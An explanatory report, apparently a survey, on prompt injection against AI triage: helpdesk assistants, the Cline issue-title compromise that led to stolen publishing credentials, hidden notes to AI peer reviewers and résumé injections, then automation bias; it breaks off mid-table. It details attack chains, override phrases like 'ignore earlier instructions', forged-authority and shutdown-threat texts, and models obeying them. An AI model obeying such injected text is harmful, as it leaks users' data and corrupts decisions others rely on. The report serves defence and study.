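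A real attacker could rewrite the text, though, which is how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke similar defences. In September, under a heading about something it got wrong, Supabase reported that the warnings and experiments with a second model that looks for dangerous text had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

Supabase's main advice is now never to connect an AI agent to production data, meaning the live data of real users. It repeats this in its current documentation and says the MCP server is only for development and testing. Real support tickets are production data, so the advice in effect rules out using the server for triage. Supabase also recognises that many people who build software alone with AI tools work directly on their live database, and these people are the least likely to follow the advice.

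Read-only access is a less drastic measure, and Supabase recommends it as the default. In this mode, the assistant cannot insert the stolen tokens into the ticket, which Willison considers enough to break the demonstrated attack. Supabase still calls prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode, because the assistant can read private data and display it. If the assistant also has a tool that reaches the internet, it can send the data out without writing to the database.

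Willison's *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* describes a demonstration by researchers at Zenity Labs. They sent a support email that became a Jira ticket, which a developer's assistant then read. In the email, they described an invented software fault and gave secret keys a harmless nickname, so that searching for a key looked like searching for the cause of the fault. They then instructed the assistant to visit a web address that included the key.

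Most programs that connect a model through MCP also ask the user to approve each action. Supabase advises users to keep this setting on, but expects them to tire of approving actions and warns that some of the text they are approving may be off-screen. Another Hacker News commenter, tptacek, proposed using two models, one to read the tickets and one to query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules, but pointed out that Cursor offered no way to do this.

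### Why the same attack worked three times

The products have little in common technically, but the attacks on them are nearly identical:

| | ServiceNow | Jira Service Management | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files the ticket | User with few rights | Outsider | Customer of the application |
| Who has the assistant read it | Administrator | Support engineer | Developer |
| What the assistant can reach | Other people's tickets | Internal data open to the engineer | The whole database |
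| What leaks | A restricted ticket | Internal data | Access tokens |
| Where the attacker reads it | Own ticket | Own ticket | Own ticket |
| Main advice from the company | Configure agents carefully | Limit access, approve changes | Keep agents away from live data |

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Support work tends to involve all three. Staff need private records to solve problems, strangers write the tickets, and both staff and strangers can read and write in them. A helpdesk assistant that can answer tickets can therefore send data out even if it has no email account or web browser.

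An assistant can't ignore every request it finds in a ticket. In the Hacker News thread, rtpg argued that a person hired to type up a page would not obey a sentence on it that said to throw the page away. TeMPOraL replied that the same typist would probably call the emergency services if the page said that people were trapped in a laboratory, and would be right to do so. So people do act on instructions in material they were only supposed to process, if the reason seems good enough.

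Tickets are a harder case than the typist's page because people write them to ask for things. A customer might reasonably ask support to look at an earlier ticket before answering. Costello's text was a malicious version of that request, and the main problem was that the sender had no right to see the earlier ticket. A person at the helpdesk might know this or check it. The assistant would have had to work it out from access rules, which gave the administrator it was serving access to everything.

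### From a leaked record to a changed priority

None of the three demonstrations changed a ticket's priority, but the same tools could have done it. In ServiceNow, the record-management agent updated an incident's description, which is in the same record as its impact and urgency. An attacker would probably change those two fields because ServiceNow makes the priority field read-only by default. If the agent changed both from 3 to 1, the fixed rule would move the ticket from priority 5 to 1.

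Waizel and colleagues say that an attacker could cause internal data in Jira to be altered as well as stolen, and they list classification among the tasks that Atlassian's server supports. If a Supabase database stores ticket priorities in a column, a single write command would be enough to change them.

Changing a ticket's priority is also easier than stealing data, because the attacker needs only an assistant that reads the ticket and can edit the queue, not private records or a way to get them out. Blocking replies to the sender or cutting off the assistant's web access would stop some leaks but would not protect the priority field. Read-only access would protect it but would also stop the assistant from doing triage. Supervised mode might work if the person who approves the changes looks at each one.

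False explanations and exaggerated urgency affect how a model judges the sender's own ticket. An attacker who controls an assistant with write access could also change other people's tickets. For example, an intruder could have the assistant lower the priority of an employee's ticket reporting the break-in, or raise the priority of many ordinary tickets so that urgent ones are hard to find.

Staff may also find such changes harder to notice than a leak. A restricted record in the wrong ticket stands out to anyone who opens it, while a changed priority looks like routine work. The system's records may also attribute the change to an administrator, because the assistant acts with that administrator's rights.

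*Attack What Matters*, a study by Mohammadi, Puri and colleagues at ServiceNow, comes closest to showing an effect on triage. It describes an automated system for red teaming, which means attacking one's own product to find its weaknesses. The researchers used the system on Now Assist for Security Operations, the version for security teams, and found injected text that changed the AI's recommendations. Their examples include manipulated phishing incidents, which are reports of fraudulent emails. These reports are a natural place for an attack because they normally include the email the fraudster wrote.

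ServiceNow's page for the study has only an abstract, which gives no success rates and no details of which recommendations changed or by how much. According to the abstract, the examples demonstrate the vulnerability "in production settings", which could mean the product as sold or a customer's live system. ServiceNow's researchers call it a vulnerability when injected text changes a recommendation, but the company told AppOmni that its linked agents behaved as intended. Manipulating a recommendation doesn't require agent discovery or write access, because the analyst who accepts the recommendation makes the change.

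## The Cline issue triage compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose code is hosted on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file issues (bug reports and requests). On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent to triage them. The agent started automatically whenever somebody filed an issue, whereas in the helpdesk demonstrations the attack began only when an employee asked an assistant to look at a ticket. Less than two months after the agent was set up, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. They probably got the credential through the triage agent.

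### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

GitHub calls this kind of automation a workflow. An event, such as a new issue, starts a list of steps that run on a temporary computer. Cline's workflow passed each new issue to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The security researcher Adnan Khan published the configuration in *Clinejection* (2026). The prompt template gave the model the role of first responder for Cline's issues, then listed the issue's number, title and author. The workflow inserted the title exactly as the sender had typed it, so any instruction in the title became part of the prompt.

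The agent had to analyse each issue and reply to it, not just pick a label, so it needed to read Cline's code and use GitHub's command-line program. Cline gave it a shell, which can run any program, along with tools for editing files and fetching web pages. Claude's GitHub integration normally starts only for people who can change the project's code. Cline switched this check off, presumably because most issues came from people without that access. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the result as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

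Cline had limited some of the agent's permissions. The agent could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code, and the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to other workflows. However, GitHub let all workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, which stores files so that workflows don't have to download them every time. One of those workflows used files from the cache to build and publish a test version of Cline every night. Anyone who could run commands in the triage workflow could put tampered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would run them with access to the publishing credentials.

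The credentials for publishing the test versions also worked for the ordinary ones. Khan explains that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, not to a single product. On npm, where Cline distributes its command-line program, the test and ordinary versions shared a package name. An attacker who got into the nightly workflow could therefore send an update to every user.

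### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository. The test issue's title contained an instruction to install extra software and a false explanation that made this look like normal preparation for triage. Claude followed the instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. Khan worked out the rest of the chain from Cline's public configuration and from earlier research on GitHub's cache.

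Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026, followed up by email on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. Khan received only a ticket number in reply. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes.

By then, somebody else had tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, investigated the case using an AI agent and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name resembling an official GitHub one had filed the issue on Cline's real repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, with a title copied from Khan's tests. Khan had left the test copy public, so anyone following Khan's activity could have read the test issues from 2 January. Five minutes after filing the issue, the sender closed it and changed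 its title to "user error", then filed more test issues over the next three days.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The unauthorised release happened that day, but the issue Bargury found predates the disclosure by 12 days.

The date of the credential theft is less clear. Bargury gives the time the sender filed the issue, but the attacker could reach the credentials only through the nightly workflow, which ran at about 02:00 UTC, so the theft probably happened on 29 January at the earliest. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which are consistent with cache tampering. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces.

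| Step | Khan | Later attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Title makes the agent run code | Demonstrated on a copy | Filed an issue copied from Khan's tests; no public record of the agent's response |
| Tampered files reach the nightly workflow | Described, not tried on Cline | Likely, given the failures from 31 January |
| Credentials leak | Described, not tried on Cline | Happened, but the date is unknown |
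| Unauthorised release | Not attempted | Published on 17 February |

Bargury concludes with high confidence that the person who filed the issue also published the release, while Khan only presumes that the publisher exploited the same flaw. Bargury also thinks the attacker was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug bounty hunters. Nobody has publicly identified the person.

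### The release of 17 February

Cline tried to revoke its credentials on 9 February, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. The management page its staff checked showed no active credentials because the exposed one didn't appear there. Khan passed on the anonymous email, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every credential.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February (3:26 a.m. in California), somebody used the remaining credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added command that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 UTC and, according to an email that Khan published, marked 2.3.0 as unsafe seven minutes later. The bad version was the newest one available for 7 hours and 57 minutes.

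The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline gives no figure of its own, but this one is plausible. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that npm counted 418,545 downloads of the package in the 30 days to 17 February, which works out at about 4,650 per eight hours.

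The number of affected people is harder to estimate, because automated build systems also download packages and the same developer may download one several times. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from another site, which had treated the number of downloads as the number of machines. Some downloads did reach real computers, since The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

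The release seems to have done little damage. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous because its background service can run commands and read credentials on the user's computer. Plate found that the release did not install or start that service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Cline says nobody accessed any user data.

A malicious version of Cline's editor extension could have been far worse, because the extension has more than 5 million installs, many of which update automatically. Cline successfully replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions from before or after that date. If the attacker had a working credential for OpenVSX, they never used it to publish anything.

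### The same weakness in other projects

Earlier in December 2025, before Cline set up its agent, the security company Aikido published a warning about this kind of workflow. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described projects that put outsiders' text into a prompt and gave the model access to powerful tools or credentials. The projects used AI products from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and the problem affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman called the setting that lets anyone start Claude's workflow "extremely dangerous", and Cline used it later that month.

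One of the affected projects was Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which also had an AI agent for triaging issues. Google had limited this agent to a short list of commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Daelman used a private copy and test credentials to show that these commands were enough to leak a secret, because the agent could write it into an issue that anyone can read. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

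But Gemini CLI's triage agent was exploitable again in April 2026. Lisichkin (2026) found in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that the agent ran in a mode that approved every command automatically and ignored the list of permitted ones. Google had kept one GitHub credential out of the agent's settings, but another step of the workflow had saved a copy in a file that the agent could read. Lisichkin's team at Pillar Security obtained real credentials from the triage agent of another Google project, Draco, and reported this on 16 April. They demonstrated a full takeover only in their own copy of Gemini CLI, where they had loosened the agent's instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the original instructions would have protected against the attack.

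Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the next day and released a corrected version of Gemini CLI on 24 April. The team had found the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories and traced its wider spread to examples Google had published for other developers to copy.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, measured how common such mistakes are. They analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI tools and found 496, or 3.7%, that an outsider could exploit. In 86.5% of these, the outsider's text came from an issue's title or body, and in 61.9% an attack could lead to commands or other tools being run. They judged this from the configurations and did not attack the projects. Of the 496 workflows, 393 used GitHub's AI Inference, so the percentages mostly describe how people set up that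 product.

Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made AI components and found that only 21 had a setting for who can start the AI. Claude's component was one of the 21, and it restricted who could start the AI by default, but Cline had turned the restriction off.

Attackers have kept trying prompt injection since the Cline incident. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an AI agent receives. They found 43 attacks, 17 of them aimed at issue triage agents. In July 2026, one attacker used a fake maintenance notice to try to make the Gemini CLI agent that looks for duplicate issues leak a credential. Nine of the 43 attacks named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the project's configuration first.

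Attacks are rare by this count, at about one in 3.3 million items, but the count leaves out instructions in visible text, such as the issue title used against Cline. It also includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

### Which change would have stopped the attack

The attacker's text entered through the issue title. Wang and colleagues advise projects to put only the issue's number in the prompt and have the agent fetch the text with restricted commands. Restricting the commands is probably the more useful half of this advice, because an agent that answers issues still has to read the title at some point. Daelman reports that when anyone could start Claude's workflow, it was almost always possible to leak a powerful credential, even if Claude had fetched the attacker's text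 itself.

The issue title would also have been hard to filter because it resembled an ordinary technical message. Deleting hidden text stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay, but it would not have helped here because the title was visible.

Removing the shell would have stopped the attack at its first step, because without a way to run code the attacker could not have tampered with the cache, even if Claude had followed the instructions in the title. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needed. Even then, a malicious title might have led the agent to post a misleading reply, and the Gemini CLI case shows that an agent can leak any secret it can read if it can also edit a public issue. The software also has to enforce the limits, which Gemini CLI failed to do.

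One way to separate the credentials would have been to keep the nightly workflow from using the shared cache, which would have left the attacker no route to them from the triage agent. Cline has since removed the cache from all workflows that handle credentials. GitHub closed the same route more generally in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow that an outsider can start on the main branch can now read the shared cache but not write to it. The announcement doesn't mention newly filed issues, but an outsider can start a workflow like Cline's, and it runs on the main branch.

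A separate npm package for the test versions would have helped less, because the attacker could still have reached the people who install them. Plate also points out that Cline had adopted a safer way of publishing that uses short-lived credentials, but apparently had not disabled the older kind. Doing so would have made the stolen npm credential useless on 17 February, but might not have stopped an attacker already running code inside the nightly workflow, which had permission to publish.

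Cline could also have acted on Khan's report sooner. If it had moved as fast as Google did in December, it would have removed the workflow by 5 January, 23 days before the attacker filed the issue. Cline has admitted that its response time was unacceptable. But a quick response only helps if an honest researcher finds the flaw first, and Cline's agent had been running for 11 days when Khan reported it. The researcher also needs a private way to report the flaw, and 102 of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues gave priority for disclosure were in repositories without one.

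Cline could still have prevented the release after the theft by revoking the right credential. Instead of relying on a management page, it now tests whether a revoked credential still works.

Removing the shell would have been the best single change Cline could have made. Sorting issues doesn't require a shell, and removing it would have worked even if nobody recognised the title as malicious. Separating the cache would also have protected the publishing credentials, but strangers could still have run commands in the triage workflow, which held Cline's Anthropic key.

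Cline removed its AI triage workflows and says that any future automation will have read-only access and no shell. Such an agent could not label an issue itself, but it could return a label for an ordinary program to apply. Wang and colleagues recommend that the program first check the label against a fixed list.

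## Hidden notes to AI peer reviewers

The attack on Cline put its instructions in an issue title that anyone could read, but other senders hide theirs in text that a model reads and a person does not see. The best measurements of this trick come from scientific peer review, in which researchers comment on and rate each other's papers before a journal or conference decides which to publish. The ratings work much like priority labels because they rank papers that compete for limited space. Some busy reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes. A *Nature* survey cited in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of researchers already use AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

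An author who expects a reviewer to use a chatbot can leave it a note in white letters on a white page, or in type too small to notice. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) first tested whether such text reaches the model. ChatGPT received it, as did programs that extract text from a PDF file. Google's Gemini website and a program that worked from a picture of the page did not, because a picture shows only what a person would see. Li and colleagues used a subtler method, a custom font that displays different letters from the ones stored in the file. A person sees a harmless line about copyright at the top of the paper, while the software extracts an instruction.

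### The papers found in July 2025

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding notes to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, often before peer review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 of these papers. Ten contained a command to ignore earlier instructions and write a positive review. Three contained an instruction for language models to recommend acceptance because of the paper's supposed merits, and two combined both texts. The other three had a long list of "review requirements", with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Such a list comes close to forged authority, since a conference might issue one like it.

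The true number is probably higher. Lin could find only notes that used familiar wording and appeared in public papers, but an author can hide a note in the version for reviewers and delete it before posting the paper online. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing.

One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the note as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this defence because a trap could use a neutral or absurd instruction, whereas these notes were all instructions to give praise. Many also had identical wording, so authors probably copied them from one another. This copying is not evidence that the notes work, and the same is true of the comment that spread between malware scripts.

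### What the notes achieved

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the copied instruction on 1,441 papers submitted to two large AI conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Human reviewers had given the papers an average rating of 5.70 out of 10. GPT-5-mini gave them an average of 6.86 without the instruction and 7.21 with it. The comments hardly changed, and repeating the instruction up to nine times in the same place made no difference.

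Zhu and colleagues had more success with a note that asked directly for a rating of 10. GPT-5-mini gave a 10 to 30% of the papers with this note, and never otherwise. Another note, which asked the model to mention only one weakness, also worked 30% of the time. Both notes worked more often on the older GPT-4o-mini, at about 57% for the rating and 81% for the single weakness.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, found no clear effect from the copied instruction. They first tried it on two rejected papers, which GPT-4o reviewed five times each. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. They then tested all five wordings found on arXiv with four different review requests, and again found no measurable effect.

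The team then wrote two notes of its own, neither of which told the model to ignore anything. One was written as if the reviewer had added it to the request, and stated a preference for acceptance and the highest scores. The other told the model that it was a reviewer who wanted to accept the paper. Both began with a marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, so the model might mistake the note for part of the reviewer's message. Imitated formatting of this kind also corrupted nearly all of Pandey and Bhujang's undefended log summaries. The marker seems to matter a great deal. In a related test, a hidden request to use certain Cyrillic letters worked at least 90% of the time with the marker and at most 5% without it.

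Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and counted the share that received at least a "borderline accept". Human reviewers gave 43% of the papers that rating or higher. The hidden note with the largest effect on the models was a simple text that called the paper really good and asked for high scores.

| Experiment | Model | Papers | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
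| Zhu and colleagues, copied instruction | GPT-5-mini | 1,441 | 6.86 | 7.21 |
| Collu and colleagues, own notes | GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.01 and 9.79 |
| Collu and colleagues, own notes | o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 8.22 and 9.39 |
| Collu and colleagues, own notes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 and 8.19 |
| Keuper, request for high scores | GPT-5-mini | 1,000 | 54% accepted | 100% accepted |
| Keuper, request for high scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 94% accepted | 100% accepted |

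Keuper also tried the opposite text, which called the paper really bad. Five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, then accepted no papers, so hidden text can affect Gemini far more than the rise from 94% to 100% suggests. Neither text had much effect on three open models. However, 56% to 70% of these models' reviews gave ratings that don't exist on the conference's scale, so the hidden text may have failed only because the models were bad at following instructions in general.

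### Why the experiments disagree

Hidden instructions had a limited effect partly because the models were already generous. GPT-4o gave rejected papers about 8 out of 10 without a hidden instruction, which left little room to raise the score. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's ratings without the instruction were 1.16 points above the human average, and the instruction added less than a third of that. If the conference had used the model's ratings to decide, 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers would have scored high enough to be accepted. An author gains little from manipulating a model that approves nearly every paper, and its ratings are of little use to a conference choosing which papers to accept.

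GPT-5-mini reacted much more strongly in Keuper's experiment than in Zhu and colleagues', and generosity doesn't explain the difference. Keuper asked for high scores, while the copied instruction was to write a positive review, which a model can do without changing its rating much. Keuper also put the text in the prompt directly before the paper instead of inside the PDF, so it may have looked more like part of the reviewer's request. Finally, Keuper counted acceptances, and moving many papers from 5 to 6 would greatly increase that count but raise the average rating only modestly.

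No experiment separated these causes, but the wording probably matters most. Zhu et al. and Collu et al. both got much larger effects from the same models when they replaced the copied instruction with a more specific request.

The reviewer's own instructions matter too. Zhu and colleagues normally gave GPT-5-mini a sample paper for each possible rating for comparison, and it rated half of the ICLR papers 8. When they instead told it to be extremely critical and assume that most submissions were flawed, only 7% got an 8. In Lin's test, hidden notes had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for critical comments. An author who hides a note therefore can't know how well it will work, even after guessing the right model.

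### Results on newer models

Some newer models are stricter reviewers than people. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on 898 papers and found that GPT-5.4 rated ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points lower than human reviewers did, while the older Llama-3.3-70B rated them 1.81 points higher. A dishonest author has more to gain from hidden instructions when the model is strict. In the same study, simple hidden instructions still raised many low-rated papers to a rating that would normally mean acceptance, although the effect differed sharply between model families.

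Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini review 20 papers containing hidden instructions, and the models mostly gave a "weak accept". The researchers report no ratings for the same papers without the instructions, so the study doesn't show how much difference the instructions made.

A benchmark from October 2026 does have this comparison. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested four automatic review systems on 50 rejected papers, with and without manipulative text after the conclusion. A separate model then estimated a rating from each written review:

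| Review system | Without hidden text | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review | 6.88 | 9.30 |
| AgentReview | 5.51 | 7.19 |
| AI Reviewer | 7.16 | 7.88 |
| Multi-Layered Review | 7.30 | 8.00 |

Multi-Layered Review, the team's own system, had the smallest average increase, but that average is misleading. The system detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and usually flagged it as a serious ethical violation. If it rated those eight papers 2, for example, the other 42 must have averaged about 9.1. The hidden text was therefore risky for the author but very effective when the system missed it.

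Teo and colleagues think their system caught some of the notes partly because it received each page as both text and a picture, and the note was missing from the picture. The AI Reviewer may have been helped instead by its final step, which combines several reviews without receiving the hidden text. The benchmark is recent, but the team's system mainly uses Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so a system with a newer model might do better.

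Training can also help AI reviewers resist hidden notes. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write such notes and another to give the same review with or without them. The second model resisted revised attacks better than fixed defences did.

### Conferences that planted their own notes

The organisers of ICML 2025, a large AI conference, condemned authors who hide notes to AI reviewers, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they compare this to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. They accepted hidden text meant only to detect whether a reviewer used a model. According to Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026 classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

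A year later, the organisers of ICML 2026 used hidden text themselves. They let reviewers state a preference between two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in every paper asking the model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use the right two by chance. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the instruction.

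The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. Together they had submitted 795 flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the total number of reviewers, so the share of reviewers caught is unknown. The 1% also understates how common the violation was, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use models. The hidden instruction didn't catch reviewers who removed it or rewrote the model's text. Removing it was easy because its existence was public knowledge for most of the review period.

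The conference deleted the flagged reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The rejected papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing in exchange for having their own work considered.

Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested the trap on leading models, and most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Adding two phrases to a review doesn't conflict with writing one, which may be why this instruction worked so much better than the copied command to ignore earlier instructions. Costello's ticket attack on ServiceNow had the same advantage.

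NeurIPS 2026 used a similar trap, which caused some confusion. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found a hidden instruction after converting a paper to a Word document. Auer blamed the authors and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding an instruction in a second paper. Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it. The NeurIPS organisers have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper.

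Lin reports that for its 2026 conference, AAAI, another AI conference, gave every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones, but the AI gave no rating. A hidden note therefore can't raise the AI's rating, although it can still corrupt the AI's comments.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants use the same trick. The job site Indeed found résumés with instructions, always in very small white type, to rate the candidate highly. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Indeed employees Akdemir and Levy tested whether such text would work on a model that scores a résumé from 0 (no evidence) to 4 on each of an employer's criteria.

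They wrote ten texts and tested each one on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompting and defence techniques, for a total of 1,200 experiments. In each experiment, the model scored 50 pairs of jobs and applicants on 485 criteria, with and without the injected text. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the number of zeros by more than chance could explain. The success rates below are the share of experiments in which the attack succeeded, not the share of résumés.

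| Injected text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The chief executive has already chosen the candidate | 46.7% |
| This is a mandatory test of the system | 39.2% |
| The model will be shut down if it gives a low score | 38.3% |
| The candidate is a struggling single parent | 30.8% |
| Plain command | 16.7% |
| The candidate is seriously ill and needs the insurance | 11.7% |
| The candidate's charity will close without the job | 8.3% |

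The text about the chief executive also contained a command and a demand for top scores, so forged authority may not fully explain its success. But the plain command did much worse, which matches what Pandey and Bhujang found in security logs. Two of the three appeals to pity in the table did even worse, which is mildly encouraging for helpdesks that worry about emotional tickets.

Attack success depended more on the model than on the text. Attacks succeeded in 0.8% of experiments on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and 9.6% on GPT-4.1, but 52.1% on the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini. A good prompt could make up for this difference. The best one put the résumé between tags, with a warning before and after it that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. With this prompt, only two of 50 attacks succeeded, both on GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model. Most models still scored honest résumés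 normally despite the false accusation, though o4-mini sometimes refused to answer.

These results cover ten fixed texts, but an applicant with access to the same model could keep revising a text at home until it worked.

### What carries over to tickets

Formatted email can hide text in the same ways a PDF can, and a helpdesk that converts email to plain text passes the hidden words to the model. Keuper didn't test email, but a hidden note in a PDF attached to a ticket would reach the model the same way as one in a paper.

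Comparing the extracted text with a picture of the page should reveal hidden text. Gharami and colleagues used a program to read the words in the picture, added simple rules for spotting instructions, and correctly sorted ten altered and ten clean papers. A helpdesk would need to be more careful because many legitimate emails contain hidden text, such as the preview line that newsletters put above the visible message. Akdemir and Levy point out that an applicant's résumé software may have added the note without permission, so hidden text doesn't prove that the sender is dishonest. It would still be a good reason to show staff the exact text the model received.

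Hiding a note keeps people from noticing it but doesn't make the model more likely to obey it. Concealment is useful in peer review, where the reviewer has at least opened the paper, but less useful in a support queue where nobody reads a ticket until the model has sorted it. Hiding a request for top priority in white text also makes a customer's claim of an honest mistake much harder to believe than if they had openly exaggerated.

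The numbers from peer review probably don't apply to helpdesks. Most papers already get a high rating from the model, while most tickets should start with a low or medium priority, so a successful note could raise a ticket much further. A paper also usually has three or four reviewers. If a manipulated model leads one of four reviewers to give an 8 instead of a 5, the average rises by only 0.75. A ticket usually has only the triage model's label until somebody opens it.

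Authors also have more to lose than most ticket senders. Their names are on the paper, they may wait months for a decision, and a conference can reject their work if it finds the note. Someone who emails a helpdesk from a throwaway address can see how quickly it responds and send a revised ticket the next day.

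## Human reviewers who accept wrong AI advice

A manipulated label does little damage if a person spots it in time. A support agent can move a ticket with exaggerated urgency back down the queue, and an analyst can reopen an alert that the triage model closed. Vendors count on this when they advise customers to have a person approve what the AI does. But people often accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence they have should lead them to reject it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

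In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations. As these teams hand more work to language models, their main concern is shifting from false alarms to attacks they miss because somebody trusted the model. The interviewers had not included prompt injection in their list of risks, but participants kept bringing it up.

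### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting wrong advice and counting how often people follow it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

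*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Its members' preferred diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

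Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the gap on the three with errors was about 29 percentage points. However, every physician had access to AI advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

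In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts each triage 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent and its reasons, a control group of 52 saw no AI output, and the rest received the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly labeled harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly labeled malicious. Bono gave each false verdict a plausible justification. The table shows how often the analysts classified the emails correctly.

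| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
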